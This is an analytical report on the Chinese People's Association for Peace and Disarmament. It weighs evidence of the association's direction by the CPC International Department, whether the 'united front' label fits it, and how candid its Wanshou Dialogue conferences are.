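# The Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament as a party-directed body: outside assessments and replies

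## What is CPAPD, and who directs it?

The Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament (CPAPD) is a peace association in Beijing, founded in June 1985. Its members are 24 Chinese organisations, including the national trade-union federation, the women's federation and the state-recognised churches. It receives foreign peace campaigners, sends delegations abroad, issues statements on nuclear weapons and hosts conferences where Chinese and foreign specialists discuss security. CPAPD describes itself as non-governmental and also works under a department of the Communist Party of China (CPC), so anyone judging the value of a conversation with it needs to understand how both can be true.

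China's party and state each conduct foreign relations. The Foreign Ministry belongs to the state. The International Department, which older texts call the International Liaison Department, belongs to the CPC's Central Committee and handles the party's relations with foreign parties and organisations. Party diplomacy is the foreign relations that the CPC conducts itself, alongside state diplomacy, as when the department's officials host a delegation from the African National Congress. People-to-people diplomacy is contact with foreign societies through associations formally outside government, such as friendship societies and peace committees. These associations reach people whom an embassy has little reason to contact. CPAPD, for example, is a counterpart to Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which has no obvious counterpart in a foreign ministry.

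United front work is harder to define. It goes back to the alliances the CPC made with other forces in the 1920s and 1930s, and it covers the party's effort to win over, or at least neutralise, people and groups outside its ranks, at home and abroad. Some authors use the term only for the work of the United Front Work Department (a separate department of the Central Committee) and the bodies under it. Others use it for a method that any part of the party may apply, including the International Department. Authors who agree on the facts about CPAPD can therefore still disagree about whether it is a united front body.

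Many of the meetings CPAPD hosts are Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, who cannot bind their governments. If serving officials join in a private capacity, the talks are usually called track 1.5. Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, runs both kinds. According to Pugwash's *Chen Huaifan* (2013), a short profile of a CPAPD official, such talks are meant to encourage creative discussion of ways to make all sides more secure. This only works if participants can say things their governments have not already said, so it matters who directs the host.

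### CPAPD's account of itself

The Union of International Associations' directory entry, *Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament (CPAPD)*, gives the founding date as 1 June 1985 and lists CPAPD as a member of the conference of NGOs that have consultative relations with the United Nations. In April 2026, CPAPD called itself "the largest non-governmental peace organization in China" in *Stance on Nuclear Disarmament and the NPT Review Conference*, a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

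The most detailed description of how the association makes decisions dates from 1993, when a member of the Canadian group Science for Peace visited the Beijing office and wrote up the visit in the group's *Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament* (1993). According to its first half, which reads like the association's own leaflet, the member organisations take decisions at a joint meeting. A secretary-general assists the president and 14 vice-presidents, and a General Office handles daily business. Money comes from the members' contributions "and other sources".

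Later accounts repeat much of this. *Report on Visit to China* (2007), by Dave Webb, a British engineering professor who went to Beijing with a CND delegation, gives the same founding date and 24 members, and adds that CPAPD had links with more than 300 NGOs and research institutes in about 90 countries. Nordquist (2025), in *Chinese association for peace visited Stockholm*, also gives 24 members and lists the aims in almost the same words as Webb. Webb put the aims in quotation marks, so both writers were most likely working from CPAPD's standard text. Their agreement shows that the self-description has been stable for decades, but does not independently confirm it.

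InfluenceWatch's *Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament*, a profile on an American conservative watchdog's website, lists CPAPD's 24 member organizations, copied from CPAPD's own site. They include the trade unions, the women's federation, the Red Cross, the federation of returned overseas Chinese, and national bodies for youth, students, journalists, writers, lawyers and doctors. The official Buddhist, Taoist, Muslim, Catholic and Protestant associations are also members, as is an association for the peaceful use of military-industrial technology. Western analysts have studied another member, the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries (CPAFFC), far more closely than CPAPD.

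The association's members are not simply private groups. The trade-union and women's federations, for instance, both accept the CPC's leadership in their charters. A joint meeting of such members could hold real votes and keep minutes, and the association could still be far from independent of the party. The rule about who decides is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it would be for a federation of, say, Canadian churches and unions.

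"Non-governmental" is still accurate in a narrow sense. The International Department is a party organ, not a ministry, so an association under it is formally outside the government. But most foreign readers will take the word to mean that the association makes its own decisions.

### The tie to the International Department

The plainest statement of CPAPD's tie to the party comes from Friends of Socialist China, a group that supports the CPC's project. Its *China will continue to be a stabilising force for peace and progress* introduces CPAPD as an association that "works under the direction of the International Department". The group sent one of its own advisers, Jenny Clegg, to speak at a CPAPD conference in May 2025, so the description can't be attributed to hostility. Nor is it a reluctant admission, since the group has no reason to find party direction embarrassing. It mentions the direction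 as background and does not explain how it works.

A Chinese official source supports the claim of party direction for at least one event. In September 2026 CPAPD and the Hubei provincial government held a commemoration of the UN's International Day of Peace in Wuhan and Hanchuan. People's Daily's *合作应对挑战 共建和平家园* (2026), a report in the party's main newspaper titled with the event's slogan ("meet challenges together, build a peaceful home"), lists the two as joint hosts and the International Department as the body that "guided" (指导) the event. Chinese event notices often name a guiding body above the hosts. The term places the department above CPAPD, but it is looser than "commanded" or "organised", and in some cases it may mean little more than sponsorship by a higher authority.

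China Daily's English-language report on the same event, *Collective efforts urged on advancing world peace* (2026), quotes CPAPD's president at length but mentions neither the International Department nor its head. *2026年国际和平日纪念活动在武汉开幕* (乐, 2026), a Chinese-language dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, lists the department's minister, Liu Haixing, among the speakers at the opening. One omission in one newspaper does not prove a policy of concealment, and the People's Daily reported the department's role in Chinese. But a foreign guest who followed only the English coverage could easily have missed it.

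Liu's appearance had precedents. His predecessor, Liu Jianchao, gave the keynote speech at the Wanshou Dialogue, CPAPD's recurring security conference, in May 2025, and the department reported on the opening session on its website. In 2007, the CND delegation that Webb described had dinner with Ma Hui, a deputy director-general of the department's bureau for North America, Oceania and Scandinavia. CPAPD had drawn up the invitation and the programme, which included the meeting with Ma. But the programme also included the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, so we cannot tell who is in charge from contact with an office alone.

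### The people at the top

Personnel records also suggest party direction, though the evidence is mixed. On 30 November 2020 CPAPD held a video conference with an institute under the president of Uzbekistan. *International Exchanges*, a round-up of CPAPD's activities from that period, identifies one of the Chinese participants as Zhou Li, a vice-president of CPAPD and former vice minister of the International Department. A retired official on a board is weak evidence of day-to-day control, since many think tanks in Washington and London have them too. Not all the vice-presidents come from the department, either. Shen Shuji, the vice-president who welcomed the CND visitors in 2007, had previously been a vice-president of the women's federation, one of CPAPD's members.

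The presidency is more informative, because the post has gone to people who held high office at the time. Xinhua's *Ma Biao* (2018) records that Ma became a vice-chairperson of the 13th Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body, in March 2018, after holding the same rank in the 12th, and that he sat on the CPC's Central Committee. He became president of CPAPD in 2019. *Global security seminar urges joint efforts to meet change and challenges* (2019), a news report from that July, lists him as both CPAPD president and vice-chairperson of the advisory body, so InfluenceWatch is wrong for 2019 when it writes that he had "previously" served in that body.

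The International Department published a report of Ma's election, dated 2 April 2019. As InfluenceWatch quotes it, Ma said CPAPD must take Xi Jinping Thought as its guidance and "closely coordinate with China's overall diplomacy". He also wanted it to play a "more active and unique role" in serving the country's overall interests. The mention of Xi Jinping Thought is ritual, since a new head of almost any Chinese public body would include it. The line about diplomacy matters more because it concerns the association's purpose, and Ma was not describing a body that might lobby Beijing to change its policy. By publishing the report, the department also treated a change of president at a "non-governmental" association as its own news.

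Ma is no longer president, although InfluenceWatch still lists him as such. Zhou (2025), in *Global peace-loving representatives attend conference in Beijing*, names Peng Qinghua as president in September 2025, and Peng still held the post at the Wuhan commemoration a year later. The handover therefore took place between July 2019 and September 2025. Peng is a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. According to *Peng Qinghua*, an encyclopaedia biography and not a strong source, he was the party's top official in Guangxi and then in Sichuan, and a member of three successive Central Committees.

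Even in its thin sense, "non-governmental" doesn't quite fit here, because the president is a senior officer of the national legislature and the co-host is a provincial government. People of Peng's rank probably lend the office standing and make speeches, while the secretariat runs it. Still, it seems very unlikely that an official at that level would take the post without the party's approval.

Judging by the names that turn up, the secretariat seems to be a small professional staff with long careers. In 1993 the Canadian visitor met Chen Huaifan, then personal secretary to the secretary-general and editor of the English edition of the association's magazine, *Peace*. By 2013 Pugwash listed a Chen Huaifan, presumably the same person, as deputy secretary-general. Tao Tao was a deputy secretary-general in 2020 and still held that title in January 2026, when he led a CPAPD visit to Tsinghua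 University's security studies centre to discuss international security, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, according to the centre (CISS, 2026).

### Policy, money and approval

CPAPD's positions follow Beijing's, as would be expected if the party directs it. The Science for Peace visitor found the policies he heard in 1993 "essentially identical to those of the Chinese government", as Premier Li Peng had set them out in that June's issue of *Peace*. The 2026 paper on the Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps to the government's familiar line, calling for the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first to create conditions for the other nuclear states to join. It accuses the United States of smearing others to escape its arms control obligations, and Japan of edging towards nuclear weapons, but does not mention China's own warheads.

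CPAPD's agreement with the government does not by itself show that the party directs it, since a peace group can sincerely share its government's views. Many Western disarmament campaigners admire China's stated commitment never to use nuclear weapons first. But the foreign visitors noticed that CPAPD put no pressure on the government. At the end of the 2007 visit, Bruce Kent, a veteran of CND, told his hosts that groups like theirs ought to push their governments on disarmament. Webb explained that Kent was hinting that CPAPD could try to influence Chinese policy instead of just introducing it to outsiders. This came from a guest who had enjoyed the trip and wanted to continue the relationship.

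Very little of the evidence comes from neutral observers. The count of 24 members, the joint meeting and the "non-governmental" label all come from CPAPD. Chinese state and party media report the department's guiding role and the presidents' other jobs, and the phrase about direction comes from a friendly foreign group. InfluenceWatch is hostile, but it relies on CPAPD's and the department's web pages for the membership and the 2019 election. This sourcing makes the association's tie to the party more credible, because the party and its friends had no motive to invent it. The evidence on the association's inner workings is limited to an old leaflet and some job titles.

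Funding is the clearest gap in CPAPD's descriptions of itself and the visitors' reports. Neither gives a budget or explains what the "other sources" of 1993 were. CPAPD could afford to be generous, and in 2007 it paid all of the CND delegation's costs except air fares, including rooms at the Diaoyutai, where the six-party talks on North Korea had taken place. The visitors' reports don't give a staff count or indicate whether any staff also hold posts in the International Department.

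There is also no account of how an event gets approved. "Guided" could mean that the department picks the theme and clears the guest list, or that it agrees to a CPAPD proposal and sends its minister to give a speech.

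## How do outside analysts describe it, and does the united front label fit?

Very few outside writers have assessed CPAPD itself. The longer analyses deal with the International Department or with CPAFFC, the friendship association. Several use "united front" for almost everything the party does among foreigners. Only some of this analysis applies to a peace association.

### Descriptions that name CPAPD

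The most direct charge appears in InfluenceWatch's profile, which reports an accusation that CPAPD is a "front" for the Chinese party-state and also calls it a public diplomacy arm of the party. Public diplomacy means explaining a country's policy to foreign publics, rather than their governments, and winning goodwill for it. The two charges differ because a front conceals who controls it, while many bodies around the world do public diplomacy openly.

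InfluenceWatch cites a single article for both the public diplomacy charge and the "front" charge, and names nobody else who has made the accusation. The article, from June 2024, is by Colin Robertson, a Canadian writing about a CPAPD conference. The public diplomacy charge would largely hold without his article, since Ma Biao told the association in 2019 to coordinate with China's overall diplomacy. The word "front" is harder to defend because it implies a hidden link, and People's Daily has openly reported the International Department's role at a CPAPD event.

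The profile's claim about the members is much weaker. It states that all 24 "have been accused of being member groups of" the United Front Work Department, but the footnote leads to CPAPD's own list of member organisations. That list can show that the Chinese Red Cross belongs to CPAPD, but not that anyone has accused it of belonging to the department. The wording is also odd, because a party department doesn't have member groups.

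The united front label is easier to defend for some of CPAPD's members than for the whole association. The United Front Work Department handles religious and overseas Chinese affairs, and in 2018 it took over the state offices for both. Seven of CPAPD's 24 members work in those fields: the five official religious associations, a peace committee of religious circles, and the federation of returned overseas Chinese. The label is a poor fit for the medical association and the society for environmental sciences.

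InfluenceWatch also mentions Tim Walz, the 2024 Democratic vice-presidential candidate. It cites a post on X saying that Walz and Li Xiaolin, then president of CPAFFC, were both listed as invited speakers for an American friendship society's 2019 convention. The only connection to CPAPD is that CPAFFC belongs to it. Nobody from CPAPD appears in the story, so it isn't evidence about CPAPD.

In 1986, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists gave a much friendlier description in a report on a visit to China. The new association's chairman was Zhou Peiyuan, an 83-year-old physicist who had gone to Pugwash conferences in the 1950s. The newsletter presented the association as a coalition that took in half the Chinese population. That figure presumably comes from adding up the people that the mass organisations say they represent, and the women's federation alone could account for most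 of it. It does not show how many Chinese people had heard of CPAPD.

### Work on the International Department

The Hoover Institution's *Chinese Influence Operations Bureaucracy* (2019), an appendix to an American report on Chinese influence, comes closest to describing CPAPD's position, although its profile of the International Department does not name CPAPD. The profile lists, among the department's functions, running "private sector" liaison organisations (quotation marks in the original) for contact with think tanks, NGOs and individuals worldwide. CPAPD does this kind of work under the department, so it is very likely one of the organisations the profile refers to.

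The appendix also explains how the department benefits from its contacts. It spots rising foreign politicians early and brings them to China, often with all expenses paid. It collects information on other countries' politics, some of it through traditional intelligence work, and sends study teams abroad to bring back lessons for China's own reforms. On this account, a foreign guest is a source for the party as well as an audience. Embassies also write up their conversations, so this is less sinister than it may sound, but a visitor to CPAPD should probably assume that somebody takes notes for the department.

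Julia Bowie argues in *International Liaison Work for the New Era* (2018) that the department uses its contacts to collect endorsements of Chinese policy. The essay does not mention CPAPD. Bowie was then managing editor of Party Watch, an American project that follows the CPC. Bowie counted about 440 exchanges with foreign parties between October 2017 and October 2018, based on meetings reported on the department's website. The department gave the most attention to neighbouring countries, above all Vietnam and Japan, which both have territorial disputes with China.

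David Shambaugh's *China's "Quiet Diplomacy"* (2007), one of the few earlier academic studies of the department, had put the number at roughly 300 a year. In the passage Bowie quotes, Shambaugh judged that no other ruling party or government came near the department's effort to maintain ties with foreign political parties and prominent people. Bowie reads the higher count as growth, but it may partly reflect fuller reporting, because it depends on what the department chose to publish.

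Bowie found that the department's officials used these meetings to ask for support for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and then publicised the support they got. They had done the same over the South China Sea in 2016, when an international tribunal was hearing a case against China's claims. The department later announced that more than 240 political parties and 280 think tanks and NGOs had publicly backed China's position. In December 2017, more than 300 foreign politicians signed a "Beijing Initiative" that praised Xi Jinping's leadership.

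Bowie doubts that the signatures show real support for Xi. A representative of the US Republican Party signed, but that does not mean the party endorses him. Critics had also accused China of overstating how much support it had on the South China Sea. Bowie thinks the meetings more likely help the department find and cultivate individual supporters inside foreign parties, which is slower and harder to see. He leaves open whether any of this works.

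CPAPD's own record offers a modest parallel. According to InfluenceWatch, it hosted the US Peace Council, an American anti-war group, in November 2023, and the group praised Xi's Global Security Initiative as a basis for rebuilding the world's security arrangements. Bowie describes this sort of endorsement, but the US Peace Council needed no persuading. The CND visitors of 2007 were harder to persuade, and they left on friendly terms while still telling their hosts to lobby Beijing. The comparison is also limited because Bowie was writing about political parties, which can sign Belt and Road agreements if they win office. A peace campaign can offer at most a statement or a sympathetic article.

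### Anne-Marie Brady's two vocabularies

Later writers took much of their language from Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. She has used two frames for this subject, and CPAPD looks rather different in each.

The older label is *waishi*, usually translated as "foreign affairs". Brady's thesis *Making the foreign serve China*, which shares its title with a 2003 book, uses the word for all of China's efforts to influence and sometimes control foreigners, and to manage Chinese citizens' contact with them. This system includes both official and "people-to-people" diplomacy. *Book gives rare insight into Chinese foreign affairs* (2004), a University of Canterbury press release for the book, adds foreign propaganda, trade and tourism. An association that invites foreign peace campaigners to Beijing easily fits this description.

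Brady worked from previously secret manuals. Under their rules, Jonathan Mirsky writes in his *Spectator* review of the book, officials who looked after foreigners had to keep clean, avoid heavy drinking, and brief their superiors on everything the foreigners asked and said. The reporting rule is relevant to CPAPD's conferences if its staff ever worked under such rules. But the thesis covers the years from 1921 to the 1990s, and the practice may have changed.

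By 2017 Brady was writing about the united front. The Wilson Center's *Magic Weapons* page summarises a policy paper named after a phrase Xi used for united front work in 2014. The paper uses New Zealand as its case study, on the ground that Beijing regards its relationship with that country as a model for others. The summary treats attempts to "guide, buy, or coerce" political influence abroad as a core task of united front work and does not mention CPAPD. In *China in Xi's "New Era"*, a journal article on the same research, Brady describes a campaign to co-opt local elites, get access to strategic information and manipulate public debate, and adds that such activities have often helped espionage.

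Those charges are serious, and they rest on what happened in New Zealand. A disarmament conference in Beijing does not warrant the same charges just because the same term could cover both. Brady's earlier frame suits CPAPD better because it accounts for the party's control of the contact without implying that every contact is an operation against the guest's country.

### What analysts say about CPAFFC

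The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, has published at least two articles on CPAFFC in its journal *China Brief*. It does not appear to have published one on CPAPD, and neither of the CPAFFC articles mentions CPAPD.

Cheryl Yu (2024), in *PRC Influence via the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries*, calls the association (CPAFFC) one of thousands of united front organisations. It works mostly with local governments, schools and civic groups. Yu's examples include a climate and technology dialogue that California's governor attended in May 2024. The host university's press release did not mention that CPAFFC was a co-host. CPAFFC has also courted American veterans of the Flying Tigers, the volunteer pilots who fought for China in the Second World War. In 2020 the US State Department pulled out of an agreement on a US-China governors' forum, accusing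 CPAFFC of trying to influence state and local leaders "malignly".

Yu's best evidence comes from Chinese sources, so the broad use of the united front label is not just a Western invention. In 2009 Li Xiaolin told a seminar that people-to-people diplomacy works through institutions that appear non-governmental but have the support of government at all levels. Li said that foreigners come to "understand and love" China and then use their influence at home in its favour. Yu also cites a 2019 text from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs for the view that people-to-people diplomacy follows from the party's united front theory. Both the institute and CPAFFC are members of CPAPD.

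Yu writes that foreigners who attend CPAFFC events condone its activities "regardless of the meetings' outcomes", because state media then show them to a Chinese audience. This part of Yu's argument has some merit and would apply equally to CPAPD's guests, but it is difficult to test. If the outcome makes no difference, no meeting could count as evidence against the charge, even one where the guests criticised China to their hosts.

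John Dotson's *China Explores Economic Outreach to U.S. States Via United Front Entities* (2019) is more measured. It examines a summit of American governors and Chinese provincial leaders held in Kentucky in May 2019. CPAFFC was one of the main Chinese sponsors, and three of its five top officials had served in Chinese embassies. Official coverage did not reveal united front bodies' role in organising the summit. Yet Dotson warned against "blind suspicion", since the American states wanted the trade and sought the contact themselves. He advised taking part with an understanding of what kind of organisation the partner is. For CPAPD's guests, that seems more useful than a rule against going.

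Analysts disagree about where CPAFFC belongs in the party-state. Yu links it to the Foreign Ministry and also puts it inside the united front system. Dotson finds its present subordination "not entirely clear" and cites both of Brady's works on its role and origins. *How the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries helps Beijing* (2024), a brief from the Prague research group Sinopsis, says more firmly that the Foreign Ministry manages and staffs CPAFFC. The brief places CPAFFC in the foreign affairs system, alongside the International Department, and treats that system as separate from the united front system. It doesn't name CPAPD, but by this classification an association under the department would also belong to foreign affairs.

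Sinopsis rejects the united front label for CPAFFC but is still very critical of the organisation, which it thinks does political harm. Its main example is Prague's 2016 sister-city agreement with Beijing, which contained a clause on China's claim to Taiwan. When a new city government tried to remove the clause, China boycotted exchanges with groups that had "Prague" in their names, including the Philharmonic Choir.

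### From CPAFFC to CPAPD

The usual reason for applying this to CPAPD is shared membership, which is weak evidence. CPAFFC belongs to CPAPD, but so does the Red Cross, and a federation does not take on the character of each of its members.

The two associations' similar methods are better evidence. Both call themselves non-governmental, though senior officials lead them. Both have staged large events with provincial governments, CPAFFC with Jiangsu in 2023 and CPAPD with Hubei in 2026. In both cases, some of the coverage that foreigners were likely to read didn't mention the body behind the event. If Li Xiaolin's account of people-to-people diplomacy describes how officials generally understand such work, CPAPD's staff probably understand theirs similarly.

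CPAFFC and CPAPD have different supervisors, however. CPAFFC's work follows from the Foreign Ministry's job of managing relations with governments, while CPAPD's International Department deals with parties, movements and individuals. Their foreign partners differ too. CPAFFC's include mayors, who can sign agreements containing a clause about Taiwan, and governors, who can bring home trade deals. Yu worries mainly that local officials know little about how the CPC works and lend it their authority without realising. This is much less of a worry with the guests at CPAPD's online dialogue on US-China relations in October 2020, who came from Brookings, the American Enterprise Institute, the Cato Institute, Harvard and the Carter Center, according to *International Exchanges*. Pugwash, which co-sponsored a workshop on East Asian security with CPAPD in January 2006, is not naive about governments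 either.

The two sets of partners overlap. In October 2023 CPAFFC co-hosted a think-tank forum that drew Joseph Nye of Harvard and Doug Bandow of Cato, much the same sort of people CPAPD meets. Some of CPAPD's visitors are volunteers from peace groups who may know no more about the party than a mayor does. The studies of CPAFFC are a fair guide to how CPAPD presents itself and what its supervisors hope for, but they can't show that CPAPD has done what CPAFFC did in Prague or Kentucky.

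### Does the label fit?

The united front label doesn't fit CPAPD in the narrow sense, because CPAPD answers to a different department. According to the Hoover Institution appendix, the United Front Work Department has a limited role abroad, aimed mainly at the Chinese diaspora, and the party assigns other institutions to influence other foreigners. British disarmament campaigners and Brookings scholars are outside the department's main audience.

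The Council for the Promotion of the Peaceful Reunification of China, which campaigns for unification with Taiwan, does meet the narrow test. The Jamestown Foundation notes in a profile of the council that the United Front Work Department's own website lists it among the units of the united front system. None of the analysts cites a similar listing for CPAPD.

Two links to the united front system complicate the picture slightly. Peter Mattis, Jamestown's president, told a Senate committee that the International Department began as a bureau of the United Front Work Department. However, *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China* (Mattis, 2025) dates its founding as a separate body to 1951, so its origin tells us little about who gives CPAPD its instructions now. The other link is through the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which Yu calls the highest-ranking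 body in the united front system. Yu counts Li Xiaolin's membership of the conference as a sign that united front officials run CPAFFC. By that test, CPAPD qualified more clearly under Ma Biao, a vice-chairperson of the conference, than it does under Peng Qinghua, who holds office in the legislature. The test therefore seems unreliable, since an organisation's place in the system surely doesn't change each time it gets a new president.

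The term "united front" also has a broader sense, which the Jamestown Foundation (2019) recognises in an editor's note to a special issue. Mattis goes further and holds that the party does united front work wherever it is present, as part of its daily business. CPAPD fits this broader sense because it seeks friends for the party among non-communists abroad.

Many other Chinese institutions also fit the broad united front label. Mattis's examples of organisations that do united front work, or have a united front office in their party committee, include the Foreign Ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China Baowu, a steel company. Putting CPAPD in the same category shows only that it is a Chinese institution that serves a party committee's interests. The broad label is a useful reminder that the party wants something from the friendship. But it can also mislead, because many readers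 will take "united front" to mean the United Front Work Department, which seems to be the confusion behind InfluenceWatch's claim about the 24 members. "A public diplomacy body under the International Department" is a longer description, but more informative for a foreign guest.

### The Chinese case for this work

Neither CPAPD nor the International Department seems to have answered the charges against CPAPD directly, though Chinese officials sometimes complain about foreign suspicion in general. At the Kentucky summit, the ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, praised Kentucky for offering "true friendship, not groundless suspicions" and blamed ill-intentioned people for stirring up a new Cold War. He was talking about trade and US-China relations, and did not address CPAFFC's place in the party-state.

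Officials have said more about why party diplomacy is worthwhile. Guo Yezhou, a vice minister of the International Department, argued in 2017 that talks between parties build a deeper consensus on values and strengthen political support for good relations between states. Song Tao, then the minister, wanted more foreign parties to "understand, support, and agree" with China's path of development. Bowie cites both statements, along with a 2017 Chinese book by Yu Hongjun that describes the task of party diplomacy as encouraging foreigners to understand and respect China's values and interests.

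The officials and their critics broadly agree that the department seeks foreign endorsement, and Song Tao would probably not object to that description. They disagree about whether this is wrong. A defender of the department could fairly say that other countries also pay for foreign politicians and scholars to visit and hope to win them over. But Mattis argues that the exchange is unequal, because Beijing would not let foreigners do most of this inside China unless the party had first co-opted the people involved. That objection has some force in CPAPD's case. CND can invite CPAPD to London and introduce its delegates to British campaigners who oppose their own government's nuclear weapons, but CPAPD has no obvious way to arrange equivalent meetings for CND in Beijing.

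Niu Haibin, a Chinese scholar whom Bowie also cites, argued in a 2014 chapter on party diplomacy that informal exchanges let political leaders "frankly exchange views" and clear up deep doubts about each other. Foreigners who have attended such meetings can judge whether that is true.

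## How independent and candid are the dialogues CPAPD hosts?

It helps to judge CPAPD's dialogues separately on independence, candour and access, because a tightly managed meeting can still be worth attending. Independence depends on who chooses the subject and the guests, and who writes the readout (the short public account that a host or participant issues afterwards). Candour means that participants say more than their governments say in public. Access means that what they say reaches decision-makers.

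Party direction probably makes the dialogues less independent and candid but improves access to officials. A host that answers to the International Department has reason to pick themes the department likes and guests who won't embarrass it. Chinese speakers know the department may hear what they said, and they have careers to protect. But the department can also bring its minister, and its staff can pass a foreigner's argument to their superiors. A Chinese peace group with no ties to the party, if one could exist, might speak more freely but have no way to pass arguments on to officials.

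### The Wanshou Dialogue

CPAPD's best-documented meeting is the Wanshou Dialogue on Global Security, a conference in Beijing. It has met four times, in June 2018, July 2019, June 2024 and May 2025, though guests have called it annual. The pandemic presumably explains most of the gap between 2019 and 2024, and there seems to have been no session in 2026. The International Department's minister attended all four. The Kazakhstan Institute for Strategic Studies (KazISS), which sent an expert in 2025, describes the conference as taking place "under the auspices" of the department.

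A host can tilt a discussion through its choice of theme, as happened in 2024. Colin Robertson, a former Canadian diplomat and one of 35 foreign guests, gives that year's theme in *Dispatch from China* (Robertson, 2024) as "the overstretching of global security". At the opening, the department's minister, Liu Jianchao, told countries not to "label everything as security related", according to *Nations urged to jointly uphold global security*, a China Daily article (Cao, 2024). Liu also attacked the building of "small yards and high fences", a phrase for American limits on technology exports. The theme was thus already a Chinese complaint about US policy. Guests could still turn the theme against China, as Robertson did when he named Chinese rearmament as one cause of the West's military spending.

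CPAPD also arranged what the guests saw. In 2024 the programme included the terracotta warriors in Xi'an, an agricultural park, five hours in a revolutionary museum in Yan'an, and the village where Xi Jinping lived as a young man during the Cultural Revolution. In 2025 KazISS's expert joined a delegation to Chongqing. Robertson called his trip an "exercise in Chinese public diplomacy". He described CPAPD as a Communist Party "creation", with its own hotel and conference facilities. He did not call it a "front", although InfluenceWatch cites his article for that charge.

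Robertson found the other guests independent-minded, though he had wondered whether they would be "fellow travellers" (sympathisers). They included former ministers from Austria and Singapore and a former South Korean security adviser. Most came from Asia, Africa and the Middle East, where the hosts most wanted to make friends, but these guests insisted that they were not a united bloc and did not want to take sides between China and the United States.

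A host can select guests for their views even when all of them speak freely. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, appeared at the 2019, 2024 and 2025 sessions. He has argued for decades that the United States should have a smaller military role in Asia. Because he sincerely holds that view, CPAPD can have an American express it by inviting him again, without scripting what he says. A prospective guest would learn more by asking who else CPAPD invited and whether it ever invites back people who have displeased it.

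### The fourth session, in three accounts

The session of 13 and 14 May 2025 is the easiest to examine because the department, the state press and a foreign guest all described it. The guest was Jenny Clegg, a British writer and CND activist sent by Friends of Socialist China. She is sympathetic to the hosts, so her doubts about the conference deserve attention.

The department's readout, which Friends of Socialist China reprinted, covers only the opening session, and Liu's speech takes up more than half of the text. Five foreign speakers get a short paragraph each. They make much the same argument, that major countries should cooperate, manage their differences and avoid confrontation, and no speaker in the readout disagrees with another.

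Clegg's account of the opening for the Morning Star, *Without multilateralism, multipolarisation is dangerous*, was livelier than the department's. In it, Pino Arlacchi, a former UN under-secretary-general, accused the European Union of a "fatalistic mindset", and Andrey Kortunov, a Russian foreign policy scholar, questioned whether a country as divided as the United States could be a responsible power. The department left out both remarks but kept Liu's own demand that Washington "completely correct" its tariffs. Since both omitted remarks criticised the West, protecting China's image can't have been the only reason for leaving them out. The department seems to have wanted a record in which the foreign guests were polite to everyone.

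China Daily reported more of the guests' reservations than the department's readout did. Cao (2025), in *China, US should talk, not tussle*, quotes Bandow as saying that "disagreements are sure to remain". In the readout, he only urges the two countries to narrow their differences. Cao also reports Kortunov's warning that more centres of power will not automatically bring security. This is awkward for a government that promotes a multipolar world, and the readout reduces it to a call for "true multilateralism".

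The department's readout does not cover the panels, where most of the argument took place. The panels included American think-tank staff, a former deputy chair of NATO's military committee and the South African Communist Party. Clegg reports that the speakers disagreed openly about Europe. A former Austrian defence minister called for "peace through strength", while others traced the war in Ukraine to a failure of common security that began when a united Germany joined NATO.

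That was a real disagreement, but it carried no risk for the hosts because none of it concerned China's conduct. Clegg's report of the discussions doesn't mention Taiwan or the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. The guests may have raised both, since Clegg had to fit two days into one article. But the disagreement about Europe is little evidence of whether the participants could have had a similar argument about Taiwan.

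The Chinese speakers mostly kept to familiar positions. A researcher from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, said that the cycles of capitalist crisis since the war were reaching a peak. New Zealand's former defence minister told Clegg privately that this seemed somewhat exaggerated. When a South African guest wondered what Donald Trump wanted, Yan Yinghua of CPAPD admitted wondering the same thing, but then returned to the party's formula about unbalanced development and the people's need for a better life.

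One Chinese scholar went a little further, calling Korea more dangerous than the tensions between India and Pakistan and describing a rivalry between two blocs, with Russia and North Korea on one side. Beijing's diplomats usually avoid speaking of those two countries as a bloc. These remarks are the best sign of Chinese candour in Clegg's report, though they aren't criticism of Chinese policy.

Clegg concluded that "some eyes were maybe opened" but that the conference was unlikely to have changed any mindsets. Party direction need not be the cause of this modest result, since two days of speeches by nearly 40 people would probably not change many minds wherever they were held.

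### Can guests criticise China to their hosts?

Foreign participants can criticize China at these dialogues, and some have. According to the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank that published a summary of the first session in 2018, American participants said China had massively built up its navy in both numbers and quality. They also criticized China's offers of joint development in the South China Sea, which they said meant "no development for anyone" because China used them to stop other countries from drilling.

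The Chinese replies at that session were close to government policy. Chinese participants called American naval patrols provocative. They said the Quad, a grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, was aimed at one country, and that the Belt and Road was essentially an economic initiative. Six years later Robertson also spoke bluntly, blaming China for "aggressive behaviour towards its neighbours". His hosts mainly told him that China's economy had not peaked. He also learned that the Chinese side was preparing for Trump's return, which was useful to know in June 2024 but not really secret.

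Foreign participants seem free to say what they like, but the Chinese participants seem much less free. Visitors can still deliver a message, though this limits what they can learn.

The public record of the 2024 session did not reflect its range of views. According to Cao, the foreign experts "commended" Xi's Global Security Initiative. Of the three Cao quotes, only Moon Chung-in, the former South Korean adviser, mentions the initiative, saying it has important implications for collective security. Robertson's account of the conference does not mention the initiative. Cao was covering the opening, so Robertson may not have spoken yet. Still, anyone who read only China Daily would have thought the foreign experts agreed with their hosts.

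There is little evidence about how much access participants have to officials. Liu gave the keynote in 2024 and 2025, and his vice-minister Lu Kang chaired the opening in 2025. Ministers often leave after speaking, and it is unclear whether Liu stayed to listen. CPAPD also reported a meeting with its president, Peng Qinghua, at the 2025 session. Neither Clegg nor Robertson claims that their remarks affected a Chinese decision.

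### Smaller expert talks

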